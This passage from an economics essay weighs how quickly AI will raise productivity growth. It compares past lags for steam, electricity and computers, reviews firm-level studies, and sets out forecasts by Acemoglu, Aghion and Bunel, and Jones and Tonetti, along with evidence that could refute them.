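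Economists try to remove this effect by adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes such a measure, which had grown only 0.2 percent over the previous year when Frey (2026) cited it in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used the same measure. *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of his work by 虎嗅网, reports that total factor productivity (TFP) grew 0.07 percent on this measure over the four quarters to early 2026, while ordinary labour productivity grew 2.5 percent. Comparing industries, Luck found no statistically significant link between the pickup and any of six measures of AI use, but he did find one with the number of workers that firms had kept on during the pandemic.

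These studies disagree about capital. The Federal Reserve research credits higher investment, whereas Luck found that growth in capital had slowed. Figures adjusted in this way also vary a lot from year to year, so a single year near zero is weak evidence. But even a sceptical reading of them makes a large AI effect before 2026 unlikely.

The household survey gives a rough idea of how much AI could have added by saving workers time. If they had turned every saved hour into extra output, productivity in August 2026 would have been higher by:

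$$\frac{2.1}{100 - 2.1} \approx 2.1 \text{ percent}$$

That averages a little under 0.6 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release, or most of the acceleration from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. The true effect is probably much smaller, because some workers will have used the saved time to work less hard, and people tend to overestimate their own efficiency. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out tasks that software hands to AI with no worker involved. The economist Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, puts AI's contribution at perhaps half a percentage point in total since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that he found no gain in TFP in 2024 or 2025.

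Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in their survey of the evidence, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They conclude that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes, but they still expect large effects later. Syverson adds that the productivity J-curve predicts a small measured effect while firms are still training staff and redesigning their work. This is a good reason not to write AI off, but it doesn't show that the gains will come, because a technology that never raised productivity would look the same at this stage.

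### What happens inside firms

In experiments on particular tasks, AI often makes workers much more productive. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, list studies in which AI made call-centre staff 14 percent more productive and helped programmers finish a task 56 percent faster. These gains are much harder to find in the results of whole firms.

The best evidence on wages and hours comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared similar workers whose employers did and did not encourage chatbot use. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation and could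 rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but very little of that turned into higher pay. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when the models were much weaker than today's. Syverson cites a 2026 revision of the study as one of several that still find remarkably little effect on employment.

American factories' productivity and profits fell at first when they adopted AI, according to *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (Kristina McElheran and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses Census data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, so the AI was mostly older industrial software, not chatbots. The losses were largest in older businesses, and about a third of the loss at older plants came from giving up established management practices, such as tracking production targets. Plants that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster in the following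 years, but this finding covers only those that survived. The same caution applies to the early French cotton mills, few of which survived.

*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026), a study of 809 American banks, reports an even larger initial loss. It estimates that adopting generative AI cut a bank's return on equity (its profit relative to its owners' capital) by 4.28 percentage points, and by more at smaller banks. The evidence is weak because Kikuchi counted a bank as an adopter if its financial reports mentioned generative AI, which is a poor measure of use, and because interest rates were rising steeply in the same period, which hurt some banks far more than others.

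In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three, less than half a point a year. Executives who used AI themselves averaged only about an hour and a half a week. American firms gave similar answers to the Census Bureau. Tabarrok reports that over a six-month period around the end of 2025, 2.3 percent said AI had increased their employment, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and the rest saw no change.

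Furman's rough division of firms into three groups would reconcile these findings. Some have become less productive because they have hired people to work out how to use AI and have gained little so far. Most have hardly begun. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well and are gaining a lot. If he is right, average productivity across the country could rise considerably as the other firms catch up, even if the models stopped improving.

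### Money

Finance is the friction that differs most from the British case, at least for AI's builders, who don't have to rely on their own profits as British cotton manufacturers did. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned, according to Reuters, that the largest cloud computing companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said that this made stress in one area more likely to spread to others.

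The railways are a closer parallel to AI than the mills, because British savers paid for the rail network within about twenty years. Many shareholders lost money when the railway boom of the 1840s ended, but trains kept running on the track. AI chips become outdated within years, so a collapse in lending could do more lasting damage to the supply of computing power than the end of the railway boom did to transport.

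The building boom may also be taking resources from others. Carollo and colleagues found that the prices of goods that data centres need, such as memory chips, have risen enough to raise overall inflation. This is a kind of crowding out, because the AI boom makes computers more expensive for everyone.

Firms need much less money to start using AI than they did to start using steam. A small firm can pay for AI by the month, while a mill owner in 1830 had to find £1,200 for an engine. In Hornbeck and colleagues' simulations, a technology that is cheap to install spreads almost at once, which would help explain why so many firms have tried AI so soon. The larger expense comes later, when a firm cleans up its data, retrains its staff and changes its procedures. Small firms may have trouble borrowing for this work, because a bank cannot easily seize an improved procedure, as it could a building,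 if the loan goes bad.

### Opposition

The American public is wary of AI. In a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Education Week reported in September that New York City had banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. The school bans have almost no effect on current output, but they could matter later if pupils start work without knowing how to use the tools, though few people know which of today's skills will still be useful by then.

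Workers' opposition to AI is quieter than opposition to machines was in Lancashire in 1779, because a worker can choose not to use AI. In a Gallup survey that Jones (2026) reported in *Why your employees aren’t using AI*, nearly half of American workers who don't use it had ethical objections or worried about privacy and security. Others felt unprepared or feared that AI would replace them. This reluctance probably slows AI less than riots slowed threshing machines, since a worker who refuses to use AI doesn't stop a colleague from using it. But it helps explain why people with nearly identical jobs use AI to such different extents.

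Mokyr's account of resistance suggests that strong opposition needs a group with a lot to lose, like the croppers. There are few such groups so far, and only about 2 percent of firms report that AI has reduced their employment. That could change as firms use AI more thoroughly. Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to have cut jobs if they used AI in more business functions and invested more in it, but they found no such link for occasional use by individual workers.

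### Law

American law has mostly affected AI developers, and only for weeks at a time. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare in October described the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. These delays matter little compared with the decades that usually separate an invention from its effect on growth. The larger risk is that developers and their customers cannot predict which models the government will hold back. A firm that has built its work around one of those models has more to lose than one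 that uses it to draft letters.

European law applies more directly to users. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and some fall on the employers that use the systems as well as on the companies that supply them. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The delay could speed up some adoption by removing a cost for now, but it could also slow adoption by cautious firms that wait until they know exactly what the rules will require.

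### Reorganisation and lock-in

The need to reorganise, which mainly affects the firms that use AI, is the clearest parallel with the past. Most firms have added AI to the way they already worked, much as the mill at Taftville put electric motors in its basement and kept the old shafts. In a 2024 article from MIT Sloan, McElheran named inertia and the cost of adjustment as perhaps the biggest barriers to adopting AI, because a firm that changes one part of its system has to change the rest at the same pace.

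Data are a large part of this cost. A model that answers customers' questions needs the firm's prices, contracts and past correspondence in a form it can read, and in many firms these are scattered across old systems or exist only in employees' heads. Appel and colleagues found signs that poor access to such information limits the more complex business uses of Claude, and that some firms may need to do costly work on their data before they can expand their use. They also found that businesses were not very sensitive to price, and that the tasks they used Claude for most tended to cost more than others. If cost mattered little to these early adopters, cheaper models alone won't do much to speed up adoption by other firms.

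Old software can keep a firm from switching to AI, much as water wheels kept American millers from switching to steam, because a company with a working billing system has little reason to pay for a new one. Young firms have less old software, so they should adopt AI faster, and Yotzov and colleagues found that they do. Large firms are also ahead in the Census figures, probably because they can spread the cost of rebuilding over more sales. Unlike a miller who switched to steam, though, a firm can usually add AI without scrapping anything, so it can easily start using AI but also easily stop at shallow use.

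Not every firm that doesn't use AI is held back by a friction. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reports that 52.7 percent of Canadian businesses have no plans to use AI, and some of them may be right that it would not be profitable. A small shop or a roofing company may have little work that current models can do. That would be a technological cause of slow adoption, like the price of coal in Lancashire.

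In the household survey, the share of American workers using AI models for their jobs stayed at about 41 percent between November 2025 and August 2026, although the models improved a great deal. If weak models had been the main obstacle, better ones should have drawn in more workers. This evidence is imperfect, because existing users may have done more with the better models, and nine months is a short time for a firm to change. It still suggests that much of what now holds back wider use lies in the firms and their staff.

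## Can past lags forecast AI's effect on growth?

Past lags can't give a reliable date for AI's effect on growth, because there are only a few of them and historians disagree about when each one started. The causes of the lags are more useful for forecasting. Economists who expect a long wait think that firms, laws and habits will change as slowly as before, while those who expect a short one think that AI will speed up these changes.

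The length of the lag matters as much as the size of the gain. Suppose AI eventually raises output by 15 percent. If the whole gain arrives over 10 years, it adds this much to growth:

$$\frac{\ln 1.15}{10} \approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points a year}$$

If the same gain takes 40 years, it adds about 0.35 percentage points a year to growth. The fast version would be about as strong as the computer boom of 1995–2004, while the slow version would be hard to distinguish from ordinary ups and downs in growth. After ten years, output would be 15 percent higher in the fast version and 3.6 percent higher in the slow one.

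### The case for a long lag

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In a 2025 guide to the argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. They divide the process into four stages, which Narayanan illustrates with examples in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users learn what to do with it, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt.

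Different constraints limit how fast each stage can go. A product has to work nearly every time, unlike a laboratory demonstration. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers had to put them on the road to discover what went wrong. The last stage can take longest because many people have to agree. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks.

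Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI often speeds up work that wasn't causing delays. Earlier software has already made much office work quick, and the remaining delays often come from rules or rivalry. If AI lets the lawyers on both sides of a case write twice as many pages, the judge has more to read and the case may take longer.

They don't think the rapid early use of chatbots counts against their argument. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. Some of their other evidence is now out of date. They pointed out that ChatGPT took a year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million, but OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Narayanan's slides put generative AI's share of American working hours at 0.5 to 3.5 percent, but a later estimate from the household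 survey is 5.3 percent. Their argument about organisations has held up better, since most firms still use AI lightly.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan noted in *AI as Normal Technology* that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about the economy, because GDP growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a gradual start doesn't show that AI is like past technologies. The objection is right, because people who expect AI to eventually replace most workers also expect small effects at first.

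### Two estimates for the next ten years

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect by multiplying the share of work that AI would take over by the money it would save there. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he assumed that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, by their value, and that using it would pay in 23 percent of those within ten years. That is 4.6 percent of all tasks. He put the average cost saving on them at 14.4 percent:

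$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

Total factor productivity (TFP) would therefore rise by 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Cotton's early contribution was small by the same arithmetic.

Acemoglu took his estimate of cost savings from experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, which helped people with short pieces of work. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In August 2026 American workers estimated that AI was saving them 2.1 percent of all working hours. If wages are about 60 percent of costs, that is a saving of 1.3 percent, twice what Acemoglu expected after ten years. His assumptions about AI now look much too low, but his productivity forecast may still prove right, because people overestimate the time they save and the measured gain so far is small.

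Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), estimated AI's effect on productivity growth in two ways. First, they compared AI with earlier technology booms. If AI matched the electricity boom of the 1920s, it would add 1.3 percentage points a year for ten years, and if it matched the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, it would add 0.8 points. Second, they applied Acemoglu's formula to their own reading of the evidence. This gave a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68, though nobody knows the right inputs to the formula.

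Using past booms to estimate the size of AI's effect avoids that problem but still requires an assumption about timing. Electricity's boom came about 40 years after the first power stations. Aghion and Bunel applied the pace of that boom to the ten years after 2024, which treats AI as if it were already where electric motors were in 1920. If AI is closer to where electric motors were in 1890, the boom may be as large as Aghion and Bunel estimate but come in a later decade.

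### The case for a short lag

The gains from electricity were delayed while factories reorganised, but AI may be able to do some of the reorganising that its adoption requires. Suppose an insurer pays £1 million for AI and £9 million for the staff time to clean up its data, rewrite old programs and draft new procedures. If the new system saves £2 million a year, the insurer recovers its money in five years. If AI agents take over two thirds of the staff work at little cost, the total falls to about £4 million, which the insurer recovers in about two years. More firms would then find the change worth making and would make it sooner.

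AI agents could do some of the work of fitting AI into businesses. No earlier technology could help with its own adoption in this way, since a steam engine could not design a mill. But there is little evidence yet of how much of this work agents can take over. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to customers such as the farm machinery maker John Deere to fit its models to their work. Agents also can't decide which department should lose staff, or make a regulator approve a new procedure. AT&T had to teach its customers to dial when it introduced automatic switches, and better switches would not have removed that need.

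AI also spreads through equipment that people already own. Edison had to build power stations and lay wires before anyone could buy electric light, while ChatGPT reached people through their phones and computers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but think it made diffusion only slightly faster, because learning to use a new tool well still takes time. AI also costs little to start using, which should speed its spread.

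Crafts, whose work on steam did most to establish the long lag, expected AI to take less time than steam or electricity. In 2021 he told the University of Sussex that Western countries had become better at using new technology because they had better science, spent more on research and had more sophisticated capital markets. He also noted that machine-learning systems are designed to improve with time. His claim about Western countries rests largely on computers, whose lag was shorter than electricity's only if one counts from the microprocessor.

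### From land to labour

Other writers think steam's lag is the wrong comparison, because AI could change what limits growth. Before the industrial revolution the limit was land, which coal then made much less important. Today the limit is labour, because firms can build as many machines as they can pay for but can't build workers. If AI and robots could do most jobs, firms could add labour by building more of them.

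The growth-accounting production function, $Y = AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, illustrates the difference. If capital's weight $\alpha$ is 0.4, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by 32 percent. If machines do most of the work and $\alpha$ is 0.9, doubling them raises output by 87 percent, and the country can then buy nearly twice as many new machines as before.

When machines do everything, investment alone keeps the economy growing. Suppose a country invests 20 percent of its income, its capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. It grows by:

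$$(0.20 \times 0.4) - 0.05 = 0.03, \text{ or 3 percent a year}$$

This is an ordinary growth rate. But if each pound of capital produced four times as much, the 0.4 would become 1.6 and growth would be 27 percent. Very fast growth therefore requires machines that can replace people and produce far more for their cost than today's machines.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, examined whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. Doubling the number of workers and machines more than doubles output, because the extra workers also come up with new ideas, which everyone can use at the same time. For most of history, extra output fed a larger population, which produced more ideas. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument is that AI workers could restore it, because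 a company can spend its profits on more of them. They also expected a one-off jump in output if automation happened quickly.

They weighed nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but still concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. The argument applies only to AI that can replace people in most work, which Erdil doesn't expect soon. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

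The British precedent is better evidence of how AI could raise growth than of how quickly it would. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's weight in production took about a century to fall by nearly half, and that output per worker never grew as fast as 1 percent a year during that century. Garfinkel argues that if AI replaces people in most kinds of work, its closest parallels are the whole Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming. Those comparisons suggest a larger effect than steam's, but both changes took far longer than ten years.

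Labour's weight in the American economy has hardly begun to fall in this way, although International Business Times reported that 2026 could be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employee pay is less than half of gross domestic income. Pay was 49.6 percent of that income in the third quarter. AI also still depends on workers to build data centres, run chip factories and maintain power lines. There seems to be no good estimate of how much of the cost of AI goes to wages. If that share stays high, a shortage of workers will limit AI too.

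### A new method of invention

Crafts thought that the industrial revolution mattered mainly because it was the "invention of a new method of invention". People had found a lasting way to connect scientific knowledge with useful products, which sped up technological progress in the long run. He thought AI might do the same by making research more productive.

Baily and colleagues compare three kinds of invention. The light bulb made work safer and easier as it spread, but it stopped raising productivity once every workshop had one. The electric dynamo kept prompting new products and new ways of working, so its effect lasted longer. The microscope made research more efficient, and such a tool can raise growth for a very long time. They find that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

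Many forecasts miss that today's growth already includes the effects of older computing, which are fading. Suppose productivity grows 1.5 percent a year and 0.5 points of that come from older software. If that contribution falls to 0.1 points while AI adds 0.4, growth stays at 1.5 percent even though AI's contribution is important.

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that AI can speed up research. In December 2026 djbinder, a writer on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025. But a proof needs no laboratory, patients or factory, so AI can probably speed up research more easily in mathematics than in other fields.

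The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues for caution even there because computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which ones to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) sets out Jones's historical evidence. American income per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Some of these inventions also made research more productive, but none changed the long-run growth rate. An ordinary desk computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s without making its owner 100 million times more productive.

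### Weak links

Jones explains this with "weak links", the tasks that limit a whole process because nothing can stand in for them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn the idea into a formula. They suppose that AI becomes infinitely good at a set of tasks that now make up a share $s$ of GDP, while everything else stays the same. Output then rises by this factor:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

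Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, every task is essential. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so if $\sigma$ is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only 2 percent.

In a larger case, Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of GDP. With their preferred $\sigma$ of 0.3, output rises by 19 percent, or about 0.9 points a year over 20 years. (Conversable Economist reports the 19 percent as the gain for half of all inputs, but the formula gives it for a third.) The result is very sensitive to $\sigma$. At 0.5 the gain is 50 percent, at 0.75 output more than triples, and at 1 the gain has no limit.

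The calculation also leaves the replaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the labour in those tasks would double. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, output would then rise by this factor:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2^{-7/3}\right)^{-3/7} \approx 1.48$$

The gain is 48 percent instead of 19. An accountant would need time to become an electrician, so part of this larger gain would come after an additional lag.

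Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up invention and invention speed up automation. They estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in the American private business sector in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people therefore shrank by about 1.7 percent a year. In the computer industry it shrank by about 4 percent a year. Whether growth feeds on itself without limit depends on this rate, $x$, in a rough formula:

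$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5 + 1.43x}{3}$$

If $\Phi$ is above 1, growth eventually explodes. At 1.7 percent it is just below 1, and at 4 percent it is about 2.

In the slow version, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the fast version, the whole economy automates at the computer industry's pace, and growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast version starts with 4.2 percent growth in 2020, which did not happen, so it could only apply to an economy that speeds up later.

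The weakest part of the work is the measurement of automation, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. In their main estimate, machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the gap could be as small as 0.1 points. The lists also include only tasks that existed in 1950, so they leave out much of the new work that people took up afterwards.

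Critics mostly question how fast AI will remove the weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement largely to economists' belief that bottlenecks seriously limit growth. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because he expects automation much earlier than Jones does. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research, describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Growth can also explode this way in Jones and Tonetti's fast version, so the two sides agree more on theory than their forecasts suggest.

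They disagree about jobs in the physical world. Kishtainy reports that the economist William Nordhaus devised tests for whether an economy is approaching explosive growth and found most of the conditions far from met, because so much of the economy is physical. AI would have to learn to cut hair and soothe crying toddlers. Jones and Tonetti's examples of physical work include rewiring an old building and helping a confused patient through the night. Progress in mathematics is weak evidence of how soon a machine will do either.

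### A few cases with disputed dates

All of these arguments draw on a very small sample. Suppose a forecaster takes the years that steam, electricity and the microprocessor needed to raise productivity visibly, and adds them to possible starting dates for AI:

| Start of the count for AI | Computers' lag (25 years) | Electricity's lag (40 years) | Steam's lag (60 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the workshop that gave the field its name | 1981 | 1996 | 2016 |
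| 2017, the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots | 2042 | 2057 | 2077 |
| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 2047 | 2062 | 2082 |

The answers span a century, and three of the dates have already passed. One could object to counting from 1956 because early AI could do very little, but the same objection applies to counting steam from Newcomen's engine of 1712. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024) imagines an observer of that engine who saw that engines would replace horses. The observer would have been right, but two centuries early for farming. In 1920 only 4 percent of American farms had a tractor, according to Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma*.

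Historians also chose these cases because the technologies succeeded. Nuclear power inspired similar hopes in the 1950s and now supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity, but nobody includes it when averaging the lags of great inventions. Forecasts based only on successes are too optimistic about the size of AI's effect, and their estimates of the lag could be too short or too long. Leaving out technologies that never raise growth makes the average lag too short. Technologies that work quickly may be left out too, which would make it too long, because the usual definition of a general-purpose technology requires a long period of improvement. The three cases are not independent either, because steam engines drove the early power stations and computers run on electricity.

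Extrapolating a trend is no safer than reasoning from a few cases. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that forecasts of AI differ mainly because people disagree about how technology changes over time, not about the technology itself. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and predicted in 1909 that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. His trend held for a while, as many trends do, but then growth slowed.

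Paul David's finding that productivity rises once about half of production has switched to a new technology is a better forecasting tool than past lags, because it depends on how far the technology has spread, not on how many years have passed. The share of American firms using AI rose by about 8 points a year between late 2025 and October 2026. At that pace, half of them would use it by the end of 2029. But electricity's halfway point was half of factory power, not half of factories, and the closest measure for AI is its share of working hours, which is still about 5 percent.

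### What the next five years could refute

The forecasts differ enough for data to rule some of them out by the end of 2031. The second column below assumes that each rate holds for five years.

| Forecast | Extra growth (points a year) | Extra output after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | under 0.1 | under 0.5% |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow version | about 0.1 | about 0.5% |
| Aghion and Bunel, median of task estimates | 0.7 | 3.5% |
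| Aghion and Bunel, from past booms | 0.8–1.3 | 4–7% |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | about 4 | about 20% |

American productivity grew about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s. If it averages that until 2031, the estimates from past booms will look wrong, and the fast version will be clearly wrong. If it averages 3 percent, Acemoglu's forecast and the slow version will look wrong, unless economists find another cause for the growth. An average near the current 2.2 percent would do little to show which forecast is right, because productivity growth has risen and fallen by that much without AI. Five years is also too short to tell whether people will always be needed for some tasks, because in the slow version the economy follows nearly the same path for 75 years either way.

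Narayanan and Kapoor have made a few testable predictions. They expected 2027 to look much like 2025. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Recent results cast doubt on that second prediction. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026. In a separate Metaculus comparison covering May to August, a team of ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points.

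Their main claim is harder to test, because they decline to describe the world of 2035 and call their thesis almost tautological. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. They would answer that better models can't remove obstacles outside the models, such as law and habit. Their argument implies working life will change slowly even if AI improves very quickly. If AI handled a third of working hours by 2031 and productivity rose to match, that would be strong evidence against their thesis.

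If AI replaces labour, the labour share should fall well below its present level as AI spreads. If it stays near half of national income until 2031, fast substitution will look unlikely. But a steady share would not rule out faster growth. In the middle case of Jones and Tonetti's model, capital's share of income settles at about 36 percent while growth keeps accelerating, because machines take over more tasks and the work left to people becomes more valuable.
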